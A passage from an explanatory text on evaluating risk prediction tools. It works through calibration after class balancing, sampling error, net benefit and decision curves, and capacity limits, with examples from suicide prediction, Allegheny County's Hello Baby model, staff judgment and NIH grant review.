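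Balancing also worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (lower is better). For coronary artery disease, it rose from 0.089 to 0.201. Giving every patient the same 11.1% risk would have scored 0.099, so the balanced model's probabilities were worse than a constant prediction, although it ranked patients as well as before.

Balancing can appear to help because the tool finds more events at the usual 50% cut-off. In the office, a predicted risk of 50% after balancing corresponds to a true risk of 2%, so flagging everyone above it gives the same result as the Youden cut-off. Lowering a calibrated tool's cut-off to 2% would flag the same people without distorting their risks. Andersen and colleagues recommend moving the cut-off instead of balancing.

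In Andersen and colleagues' study, deleting non-events did raise the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar in intensive care, a dataset with 3.7 million measurements, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. That model and one for cardiovascular death were badly calibrated even without balancing, so leaving the data alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. They tested only equal proportions of events and non-events, and milder balancing might do less harm.

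*Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* reports similar evidence on ranking. Training models at the same class imbalance as in actual use improved the area under the precision-recall curve.

### How far chance can move a tier

An observed rate is an estimate, and a tier with few events gives a poor one. The standard error of a rate is

√(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ cases)

and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For the office's top tier, the standard error is √(0.094 × 0.906 ÷ 500) = 1.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 6.8% to 12.0%. The multiple of the base rate could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 6.

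For rare events, the relative error in a tier's observed rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events. A smaller study with 12 events among 100 top-tier cases would have a rate of 12%, with an interval from about 6% to 18%. Finer tiers increase this error because each has fewer events.

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* shows what a table looks like when events run out. Its model predicted suicidal behaviour among 7,560 people with multiple sclerosis, of whom 52 had an event, a base rate of 0.7%. The AUC was 0.77. Subtracting the counts at each cut-off from those at the next gives these tiers:

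| Tier, from the highest scores | People | Events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Second | 311 | 11 | 3.5% |
| Third | 383 | 7 | 1.8% |
| Fourth | 765 | 14 | 1.8% |
| Everyone else | 6,025 | 19 | 0.3% |

The highest-scoring tier seems safer than the next, but it had only one event, which is too few to support that conclusion. If its true rate were the same 3.5% as the next tier's, a study would still find one event or none in it about a quarter of the time. Its true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 7%. Merging the two tiers gives a more useful estimate of 3.1% (12 events in 387 people).

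The AUC has its own sampling error, for which Hanley and McNeil give a formula. With A for the AUC, m events and n non-events, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

Q1 is the chance that two random events both outscore one random non-event, and Q2 is the chance that one random event outscores two random non-events. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A ÷ (2 − A) and 2A² ÷ (1 + A). For an AUC of 0.75 these are 0.600 and 0.643.

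With 50 events and 1,950 non-events, the numerator is 158.6 and the denominator is 97,500. The standard error is therefore 0.040, and the 95% interval is 0.75 ± 0.08, or 0.67 to 0.83. With a study of this size, we could not tell a mediocre tool from a good one.

The term with n makes up 156.6 of the 158.6, so n almost cancels out and the standard error is close to √((Q2 − A²) ÷ m). Collecting ten times as many non-events would leave it at 0.040, while collecting four times as many events would halve it. The approximations for Q1 and Q2 tend to overstate the standard error. If the scores follow normal distributions, as the office's do, the standard error with 50 events is 0.034, and the interval is ± 0.07.

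Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, tested whether the number of events or the event rate drives the error. They started with the records of 3,081,420 patients with a mental health visit, of whom 0.92% attempted suicide. Using models fitted to these records, they simulated outcomes at rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, in datasets of 5,000 to one million patients. In each of 2,500 repetitions per scenario, they trained a model and estimated its AUC by cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth. They compared these estimates with the model's performance on 1.6 million fresh records.

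The error in the AUC depended on the number of events. The AUC's bias was close to zero once there were about 1,000 events, whatever the event rate. The error in sensitivity also depended on the number of events, while the error in PPV depended on both the number of events and the event rate.

The figure of 1,000 comes from one kind of data with 149 predictors, and Minus and colleagues did not vary how strongly the predictors related to the outcome. It applies to building a model and testing it on the same dataset. Testing a finished score on new cases avoids the bias from reusing the data, but the result still has the sampling error given by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

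Models fitted to few events also perform worse. With 10,000 patients at the 1.84% rate, about 184 events, ordinary logistic regression reached a true AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.847 with a million patients. Ridge regression, which limits the weight given to each predictor, lost much less, reaching 0.814 with 10,000 patients.

In the simulation, PPV could also be noisy in a narrow top tier. For ridge regression with about 184 events, PPV in the top 1% averaged 34%, with a 95% interval 22 percentage points wide. In the top 10%, PPV was 9%, with an interval under 4 points wide.

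### A real table: newborns in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, launched the Hello Baby programme in 2020 to support new parents. A model scores newborns on the risk that the authorities will place them in foster care before the age of three. The county uses a separate tool to screen calls to its child protection hotline. The highest-scoring 5% of families qualify for the Priority tier, which offers a family engagement specialist and a social worker. Taking part is voluntary.

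Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado (2020), in *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County*, trained the model on 39,365 births from 2012 to 2015 and tested it on another 13,155, keeping siblings in the same group. Their percentages imply these counts for the test group:

| Tier | Births | Removals | Observed rate | Multiple of base rate | Share of all removals |
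|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 662 | 132 | 19.9% | 10.8 | 54.1% |
| Family Support | 3,204 | 104 | 3.2% | 1.8 | 42.6% |
| Universal | 9,289 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| All | 13,155 | 244 | 1.9% | 1 | 100% |

*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article on the same model, reports an AUC of 0.93. Its abstract swaps the labels for precision and recall, giving "recall of 19.93%, and precision of 54.10%". According to the main text, the removal rate in the top tier was 19.9% (the precision), and the tier accounted for 54% of removals (the recall).

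A reader can catch the mistake by checking the ceiling on the multiple. For the tier, which held 5% of births, a precision of 54% would mean about 358 removals among its 662 children, but the whole test group had only 244. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated in their 2020 report that even a model that placed every removal in its top 5% would have a precision of only 36%.

The base rate and the size of the top tier are almost the same as in the office, so comparing the two tables shows the effect of a higher AUC. Raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.93 roughly doubles the observed rate in the top tier, from 9.4% to 19.9%, and the share of all events that fall in that tier, from 23.5% to 54.1%. Four in five children in the tier still stayed out of foster care. Whether a one-in-five risk justifies the offer depends on what the offer costs and achieves.

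These figures cannot be calculated exactly from the AUC alone. Under the normal model, a tool with an AUC of 0.93 would put just over 60% of removals in its top 5%, compared with 54% in the data.

The Hello Baby publications also report a relative risk of 22 for the Priority tier, twice the multiple in the table. Both numbers are correct, but the relative risk compares Priority children with the other 95% of newborns, whose removal rate was 0.9%, while the multiple compares them with all newborns, Priority children included. The gap between the two numbers grows as a tier contains a larger share of the events, so a reader needs to know which comparison a "times the risk" claim uses.

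The table has no predicted risks, so it shows how well the model ranks families but not whether its probabilities are right. Accurate probabilities matter less when a programme fills a fixed number of places from the top of the list. Comparing groups within a tier still tests one aspect of calibration.

In the Priority tier, the removal rate was lower for non-White children (16.0%, 95% interval 12.3% to 19.8%) than for White children (24.8%, 95% interval 19.9% to 29.8%). Rates of other family adversities, such as homelessness or a mother's jail booking, were similar, at 38% for non-White children and 40% for White children. Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude from this that needs within each tier are fairly similar.

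Removal is also an official decision, not a direct measure of harm, so the researchers checked the model against outcomes it was not trained to predict. One of these outcomes combined deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment with near-deaths from maltreatment. The 52,520 births in the study included 93 such cases. The published rates imply 21 in the Priority tier, 50 in Family Support and 22 in Universal.

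For this outcome, the top 5% had 4.5 times the average risk and accounted for 23% of the events, almost the same as with the office's tool. About 99 in 100 Priority children had no such event, and the Family Support tier contained more than twice as many cases as the Priority tier.

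## How to compute whether acting on the score pays

Whether a 9.4% event rate in the office's top tier is high enough to justify acting depends on how the harm of a false flag compares with the harm of a missed event. Decision theory turns that comparison into a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which acting on a case is worthwhile. An analyst can then use the threshold to express what a tool adds as a single number.

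### From the cost of two errors to a threshold

Let B be the benefit of acting on an event instead of missing it, and C the cost of acting on a non-event instead of leaving it alone. Acting on a case with risk p brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so the average gain is p × B − (1 − p) × C. The gain is zero when p ÷ (1 − p) = C ÷ B, which gives

threshold probability = C ÷ (B + C)

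If missing an event is 19 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Few people can state such a ratio directly. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) suggest asking instead how many cases a person would act on to find one event. Their example is a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That urologist accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so the threshold is 10%.

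The threshold also depends on how well the action works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the threshold. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%.

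### Net benefit

Net benefit counts true flags and subtracts false ones, after converting the false flags into the same unit:

net benefit = (true flags − false flags × threshold odds) ÷ number of cases

The threshold odds are the threshold probability divided by one minus itself, so a 5% threshold gives odds of 1/19. Multiplying net benefit by 10,000 gives net true flags per 10,000 cases. A tool that scores 50 on this scale does as much good as one that finds 50 events and raises no false flags. In the office, a perfect tool scores 200, and acting on no one scores zero.

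The formula implies that acting on the flagged people does more good than acting on no one exactly when the PPV is higher than the threshold probability. A PPV of 6% is therefore high enough at a threshold of 2% but too low at a threshold of 10%.

A tool also has to do better than acting on everyone. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. Doing biopsies only on those 72 would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss three aggressive tumours. At a threshold of 10%, a biopsy for every man scores 25 − 75 ÷ 9 = 16.7 net true flags and using the marker scores 22 − 50 ÷ 9 = 16.4, so a biopsy for every man is better. At a threshold of 20%, using the marker is better, with a score of 9.5 against 6.3. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity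 of 33% are the same at both thresholds, so they don't show which policy is better.

### The office's decision curve

Net benefit at a given threshold depends on the office's cut-off. When predicted risks are accurate, net benefit is highest if the office flags every case whose risk is at or above the threshold. On the ROC curve, this cut-off is the point where the slope equals the threshold odds times the number of non-events per event. The office has 49 non-events per event, and a 5% threshold has odds of 1 to 19, so the slope is 49 ÷ 19, or about 2.6.

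The table gives the results at the best cut-off for each threshold, calculated from unrounded counts. The last three columns are in net true flags per 10,000 cases.

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Tool | Acting on everyone | Tool's lead over the better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 178 | 5,907 | 118 | 101 | 17 |
| 2% | 137 | 3,103 | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| 5% | 61 | 693 | 24 | −316 | 24 |
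| 10% | 19 | 119 | 6 | −889 | 6 |
| 20% | 3 | 9 | 0.8 | −2,250 | 0.8 |

The default in the last column is whichever is better, acting on everyone or on no one. (The staff's own choices are a further alternative, which the next section takes up.)

A decision curve graphs such a table, with the threshold on the horizontal axis, the net benefit on the vertical axis, and one line for each policy. To draw the line for acting on the score, an analyst picks a threshold, counts the true and false flags among cases with a predicted risk at or above it, computes the net benefit, and repeats this across a range of thresholds. The line for acting on no one is flat at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the total number of events, because false flags have no weight at a threshold of zero, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate.

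The highest line on the graph at a given threshold shows the most useful option there. Vickers and colleagues recommend a tool if its line is the highest across the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold. A higher score at one threshold than at another doesn't always mean the tool is more useful there. The office's tool scores 118 at 1% and 73 at 2%, but it is more useful at 2%, because at 1% the office could score 101 by acting on every case without any tool, so the tool adds only 17.

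The tool's lead is greatest when the threshold equals the base rate, where acting on everyone and acting on no one are equally good. If acting is very cheap, as with a letter, the office should act on nearly everyone, and at a threshold of 0.5% the tool's lead is under 3. If acting is expensive, few cases reach the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the best use of the tool is to flag about a dozen cases out of 10,000, three of which are events.

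These figures assume that the predicted risks are accurate. If staff used the inflated tool from the calibration tables and acted on every case with a stated risk above 5%, they would act on nearly everyone, for a net benefit of −313. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives an example with a 20% base rate and several versions of one model, all with an AUC of 0.75. At a threshold of 10%, the accurate version scores 1,236 net true flags per 10,000, acting on everyone scores 1,111, and a version that underestimates risk scores 986. A doctor would do better to treat everyone than to use the version that underestimates risk.

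*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) cites a proof that if predicted risks match observed rates at every level of risk, acting on them is never worse than acting on everyone or on no one. Chi and Birbil also build simple scoring systems that maximise net benefit during training, over a range of thresholds chosen beforehand, rather than using it only to judge finished models.

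### Why the gain is small when events are rare

At its best threshold, the office's tool achieves 73 of a possible 200 net true flags, or 37% of the maximum, but this is only 73 per 10,000 cases. A tool can achieve a large share of the maximum even when the absolute gain is small. *Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance* (Katki, 2018) proposes a measure of the absolute gain.

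Before a test, the best estimate of a person's risk is the base rate. A positive result raises the estimate to the PPV, and a negative result lowers it to the rate among unflagged cases. Mean risk stratification is the average size of that change. At the 2% threshold, the office's tool flags 32% of cases, and their estimated risk rises from 2% to 4.2%. The estimated risk of the other 68% falls to 0.9%, so the average change across all cases is 1.4 percentage points.

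Katki shows that this average can be written as

mean risk stratification = 2π(1 − π) × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where π is the base rate. The last term is Youden's index, which is at most 1, so the measure cannot exceed 2π(1 − π). At a base rate of 2%, the ceiling is 3.9 percentage points. Even a perfect test would change the average person's estimated risk by no more than that, because most people learn only that their risk is zero instead of 2%.

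Halving the measure and dividing by one minus the threshold gives the gain in net benefit over picking the same number of cases at random. For the office at the 2% threshold, that is 0.0072 ÷ 0.98 = 0.0073, or 73 per 10,000, as in the table. When the threshold equals the base rate, net benefit, counted in net true flags, is the number of events times Youden's index, here 200 × 0.367 ≈ 73.

Youden's index, and an AUC calculated from a single cut-off, therefore measure the share of the possible gain that a test achieves, while the base rate determines how large that possible gain is. A test with an AUC of 0.95 at one cut-off achieves 90% of the possible gain, but if one person in 1,000 has the disease, its mean risk stratification is only 0.18 percentage points. A weak test with an AUC of 0.60 reaches 0.78 points for a disease that affects one person in 50. Assel and colleagues' accurate model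 and the office's tool both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a threshold equal to the base rate, the model gains 716 net true flags per 10,000 and the tool gains 73, because events are ten times as common in the model's case.

Katki applied mean risk stratification to inherited mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, which cause high risks of breast and ovarian cancer. British and American guidance at the time offered a genetic test to women whose family history gave them at least a 10% chance of carrying a mutation. In data on 4,589 Ashkenazi Jewish volunteers, 102 of them carriers, mean risk stratification was about 1.7 percentage points at any threshold between 0.78% and 5%, but only 1.1 points at 10%. People above the 10% threshold were 12.6 points more likely to carry a mutation than people below it, compared with 3.4 points at the 0.78% threshold. But only 4.5% of volunteers were above 10%,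 so that threshold gave most of them almost no information about their risk. Testing the 44% of women above 0.78% would have found 80% of carriers.

Mean risk stratification gives the same weight to a change in the risk of a rash as to an equal change in the risk of death. A small value shows that a test gives little information per person, but that information may still be valuable.

### When the number of places is fixed

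Net benefit assumes that the office can act on every case above its threshold, but many programmes have a fixed number of places and fill them from the top of the list. With 500 places, the office would reach 47 events and 453 non-events. At a 2% threshold, that gives 47 − 453 ÷ 49, or about 38 net true flags, around half of the 73 it would get without the limit.

The office could spend extra money on improving the ranking or adding places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, began the formal study of this choice and argued that prediction is "only a small piece of the puzzle" when the goal is welfare. Doubling the office's places to 1,000 would raise the number of events reached from 47 to 72. To reach 72 events with 500 places, the tool would need an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.75. With an AUC of 0.80, it would reach 61 events, as many as the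 existing tool would reach with about 270 more places.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study programmes that try to find the people in greatest need. They measure a programme by the share of those people it reaches, and compare the two ways of improving it with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from more places ÷ gain from better prediction

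In one model, need and predicted need are normally distributed, and R² is the share of the variation in need that the predictions explain. To choose between adding places and improving predictions, a planner can divide the benefit of a small increase in the share of the population that gets a place by the benefit of an equally large increase in R². The planner should add places if their cost relative to better prediction is below this ratio, and otherwise improve the predictions.

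They find that better prediction helps more than adding places when the predictions explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. In between, adding places usually helps more. The ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the people in need make up 3% to 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in need. When places are very scarce, the ratio becomes very large.

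The office falls outside those conditions because only 2% of its cases are events and it has more places than events, but the same model can be applied to it. A score that puts 23% of events in the top 5% of cases has an R² of about 0.16, and the ratio is about 3.6. Adding a hundred places would reach about six more events, while raising R² by 0.01 would reach about two more.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested the theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells lasted over a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. With places for 10% of jobseekers, the employment service would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and with places for 25% it would reach 56%. To reach three quarters of them, it would need places for about 40% of jobseekers. As the theory predicts,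 adding places did more than improving the model when places were scarce. A decision tree that fits on one page lost only 1% to 8% of the full model's value, so an agency could use the tree and spend the savings on places.

The ratio depends on the units, and adding 0.01 to R² may not cost the same as adding places for 1% of the population, so a planner has to supply the costs. The model also assumes that a false flag does no harm, which is reasonable for job counselling but not for detention, where extra places would mean detaining more people who would not have offended. A fixed number of places sets a threshold at the risk of the last case to get one, which is about 6% for the office's 500 places. Adding places is worthwhile only if the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile is lower than that.

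### Suicide prediction, where a very low PPV may be enough

Suicide prediction is the strongest case against judging a tool by its PPV. Psychiatrists have complained about its false alarms for decades. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the patients classed as high risk did not die by suicide, while more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that risk assessment cannot guide prevention and that services should offer every patient an adequate standard of care.

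Many newer suicide prediction models have an AUC above 0.8 but a low PPV. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a review of 64 models, found that most had good overall accuracy and that most had a PPV of 1% or lower for death by suicide. It concluded that their "accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0". The models in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* had an AUC of 0.86 for suicide deaths after mental health visits. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides, but only 0.26% of the patients in that group died by suicide within 90 days.

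Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The pooled likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. They then worked out what a ratio of 10 would mean at different yearly base rates:

| Outcome and population | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
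| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues found the algorithms no better than traditional risk scales and judged them too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, asked how high a model's PPV must be for it to be cost-effective to act on its predictions. They simulated American primary care patients, of whom about 175 per 100,000 attempt suicide each year and 15 per 100,000 die by suicide. Each patient the model flags has an extra appointment costing $76, then gets either a safety plan with follow-up calls or a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The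 researchers counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system at most $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained (a year of life weighted by the person's health).

| | Follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per treated patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at a 5% false positive rate | 17% | 36% |
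| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

The cost of preventing one attempt shows why such low PPVs are enough. At a PPV of 0.8%, follow-up calls prevent about one attempt for every 740 flagged patients. Each flag costs about $171, so preventing one attempt costs about $127,000. The same calculation for therapy at a PPV of 1.7% gives about $130,000. Therapy costs more per patient but also prevents more attempts, and the two thresholds imply nearly the same cost per attempt prevented. About one attempt in eleven is fatal, so the cost per death prevented is roughly $1.4 million.

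Three published models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at a 5% false positive rate. All three exceed the sensitivity required for follow-up calls, and the best exceeds that required for therapy. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already act on similarly low risks elsewhere. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%, and bone-strengthening drugs once the yearly risk of a hip fracture passes 0.3%.

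The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the calls prevented half as many attempts, the required PPV would double to 1.6%. If society would pay only $50,000 for a quality-adjusted life year, the required sensitivity for calls would rise from 17% to 57%, which none of the three models reaches. The 95% intervals for the required sensitivity are also wide, 7% to 37% for calls and 23% to 60% for therapy. The most serious weakness, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge, is that most evidence for these treatments comes from people who sought help in an emergency department, often after an attempt. Nobody had shown that the treatments work for patients whom an algorithm picks out at a routine visit. Ross and colleagues recommended pilot projects and advised against large-scale use.

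Spittal and colleagues reply to this study that a strict cut-off gives help to only a few people and misses more than half of those who will harm themselves. That is true, but the people it misses would also get no help if there were no tool and no programme. The objection matters only if the health system could afford to help everyone.

Whether a score can add value depends on the base rate. In primary care, 0.175% of patients attempt suicide in a year, well below the 0.8% that would justify follow-up calls. Calling everyone would cost too much, but a tool that finds a group above 0.8% could make the programme worthwhile. Among people a hospital has just treated for self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year. If the 0.8% threshold is even roughly right for them, the hospital should call all of them, and a score would add almost nothing. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessment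 and aftercare for all such patients. Their advice is sound for that group, but prediction could still be useful in primary care.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend prediction on similar grounds, arguing that PPV means little unless we know the action, the population and the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. They cite an economic study of OxMIS, a tool that Fazel helped to develop for people with severe mental illness. The study found that using OxMIS in England with a threshold of 1% could save money and slightly improve health.

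*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 167 models by the same group, gives less reason for confidence in the field as a whole. When researchers tested models on new populations, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to models in other areas of medicine. But developers had checked calibration for only 9% of the models, and other researchers had tested only 8% on new data. Of 41 models whose developers had balanced the training data, only one was recalibrated afterwards. Five models had good discrimination and calibration on new data. For most of the others, we don't know what a stated risk of 1% means, so we can't compare it with a threshold.

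### Objections to net benefit

Vickers and colleagues answer the most common objection, that the threshold is subjective, by arguing that any decision based on a risk requires one, stated or not. If nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, a model that predicts it cannot guide a decision. A decision curve also covers a range of thresholds, and Vickers and colleagues describe how a urologist might set that range. Nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the biopsy itself causes an infection in about 4% of men, and few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%. If a tool has the highest net benefit throughout that range, the exact threshold doesn't matter.

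Vickers and colleagues leave the choice of threshold range to the researchers. They do not think patients need to take part directly, but say researchers should allow for differences between patients. This works reasonably well in medicine, where the same patient suffers from a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy. In a bail hearing, a false flag harms the defendant, but a missed event may harm someone else. If only the court or the tool's developer chooses the range, it may leave out thresholds that defendants would think fair.

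Seyedsalehi and colleagues found decision curves for only seven of the 167 suicide models, in two studies. Both studies used the curve to choose the threshold. They should have set a reasonable range of thresholds beforehand, based on the harms of a false flag and a missed case. Researchers can't learn how much harm a false flag does from the threshold at which a tool does best.

Another objection is that net benefit ignores the cost of the tool. Vickers and colleagues handle this by asking how many cases people would be willing to score to find one event if the score were perfect. If the office's answer were 500, it would subtract 1/500 of a true flag for each case scored, or 20 net true flags per 10,000 cases. The tool's net benefit at a 5% threshold would then fall from 24 to 4, and at 10% it would be negative.

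Vickers and colleagues consider statistical significance largely irrelevant to the choice between policies. A person choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference could be due to chance. That reasoning holds when both options cost the same to adopt. With a new tool and a rare event, the uncertainty can be large enough to matter. In a study of 10,000 cases like the office's, the 95% interval for the net benefit would run from about 9 to 40 at a 5% threshold and from about −3 to 15 at a 10% threshold. An office that has to pay for software and training might reasonably collect more data first.

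Net benefit also assumes that people act on the threshold they have chosen. In practice, a doctor may order a biopsy out of anxiety despite a low predicted risk, or be too busy to act on a high one. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing decision curves with impact studies, which measure how using the tool affects doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such study for any suicide prediction model.

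## Past decisions as the standard to beat

A decision curve compares a tool with acting on everyone and with acting on no one, but few organisations do either. The office's staff used their own judgment to pick 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, and a manager offered the tool will want to know whether it picks better than the staff did. That requires measuring the staff's choices the same way as the tool's.

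### How well the staff's choices predicted events

The simplest check compares the event rate among the cases the staff picked with the rate among the cases they passed over.

| | Events | Non-events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked | 50 | 1,950 | 2.5% |
| Passed over | 150 | 7,850 | 1.9% |

If the choices had nothing to do with the outcome, both rates would be close to 2%. The staff picked 25% of the events (50 of 200) and 19.9% of the non-events (1,950 of 9,800), so the likelihood ratio of a pick is 25 ÷ 19.9 = 1.26. A pick raised the odds of an event only from 1:49 to 1:39. Decisions are weakly diagnostic when, like these, they are nearly as common among non-events as among events.

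A yes-or-no decision also has an AUC, because it is a score with only two values. Counting pairs of one event and one non-event, with ties as half, gives

AUC of a decision = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) ÷ 2

The staff's AUC is (1 + 0.25 − 0.199) ÷ 2 = 0.53. Comparing this with the tool's 0.75 is a little unfair to the staff, because the tool's AUC also reflects how well it ranks cases within each group, which yes-or-no decisions cannot do. If the tool gave a yes to its top 2,000 cases and a no to the rest, its AUC would be 0.67.

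Even 10,000 cases leave some doubt about whether the staff did better than chance. Someone who picked 2,000 cases at random would find 40 events on average, and 50 or more about one time in twenty.

### The same number of cases

The office should compare the tool with the staff at the same workload, because picking more cases usually finds more events. Picking 2,000 cases at random would find 40 events on average, while the staff find 50 and the tool finds 107. The tool could find as many events as the staff in about 560 cases.

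The tool therefore finds more than twice as many events as the staff for the same work. Whether the work is worth doing depends on the threshold probability. The last three columns give net true flags per 10,000 cases.

| Who chooses the 2,000 cases | Events found | Event rate among them | 2% threshold | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 40 | 2.0% | 0 | −63 | −178 |
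| Staff | 50 | 2.5% | 10 | −53 | −167 |
| Tool | 107 | 5.4% | 68 | 7 | −103 |

If acting is worthwhile only above a 10% risk, the staff's selection and the tool's both do net harm, and acting on no one would be better. The tool does double the detection rate of current practice, but that is no reason to keep acting on 2,000 cases. If a law or contract requires the office to handle that many, it should still use the tool to choose them, because the tool's selection does less harm. If the office can decide how many to handle, it should flag only the 138 or so cases with a predicted risk above 10%, for a gain of 6.

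The two event rates in the first table also show the thresholds at which a set of past decisions was better than acting on no one or on everyone. A selection beats acting on no one if the threshold is below the event rate of the selected cases (the PPV), and it beats acting on everyone if the threshold is above the event rate of the cases passed over. The staff's choices therefore beat both defaults only for thresholds between 1.9% and 2.5%. For the tool's 2,000 cases, the range is 1.2% to 5.4%.

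### Taylor and Russell's tables

Employers who test job applicants face the same problem, and in 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for them. The tables give the PPV, here the share of those hired who turn out satisfactory, based on three numbers. These are the test's validity (the correlation between test scores and later job performance), the base rate (the share of applicants who would do the job satisfactorily), and the share of applicants the employer hires. The tables assume that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution.

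In this model, the tool's top 2,000 cases correspond to a validity of about 0.4 and the staff's choices to about 0.07. The same model gives the PPV of a test with a validity of 0.4 under other conditions:

| Base rate | Select 50% | Select 20% | Select 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 72% | 81% |
| 20% | 29% | 38% | 49% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 9.3% |

The same test can therefore be right for about four in five of the people it selects, or for about one in thirty. Taylor and Russell drew an encouraging lesson for psychologists of the time, who often dismissed a validity of 0.4 because it explains only 16% of the variation in performance. With such a test, an employer who hires one applicant in twenty from a pool where half would do well gets 81% good hires instead of 50%.

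In the bottom row, selecting 5% of the cases multiplies the event rate by more than four, a far larger factor than in the top row, but raises it by only seven percentage points, compared with 31 in the top row. The share of cases selected, shown in the columns, also matters. An organisation that acts on half of its cases can at most double the event rate among them, however good its test.

### Reviewers of research grants

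Reviewers of research proposals also make predictions of this kind. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists judge grant applications, and many applications receive a percentile score based on that judgment. Lower scores are better, and the NIH funds the best-scored applications first. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall examined 102,740 funded grants with scores of 20 or better. The scores separated grants whose papers gathered more than the median number of citations from the rest with an AUC of 0.54, about the same as the office staff's. Rare outcomes didn't cause this low AUC, since half the grants counted as events.

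The percentile score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Of 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just identify the best fifth of applications, with the choice among them made by lottery or according to the agency's priorities.

Li and Agha's earlier analysis of the same NIH data reached a more favourable conclusion. *What does peer review know?*, an article in the newsletter New Things Under the Sun, reports that they found grants with better scores had more publications, patents and citations, even when compared with grants to similar applicants in the same year and field. The top-scoring proposals were twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most cited 0.1%. Li and Agha included grants with scores worse than 40, which Fang and colleagues left out because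 such applications would have no chance of funding today.

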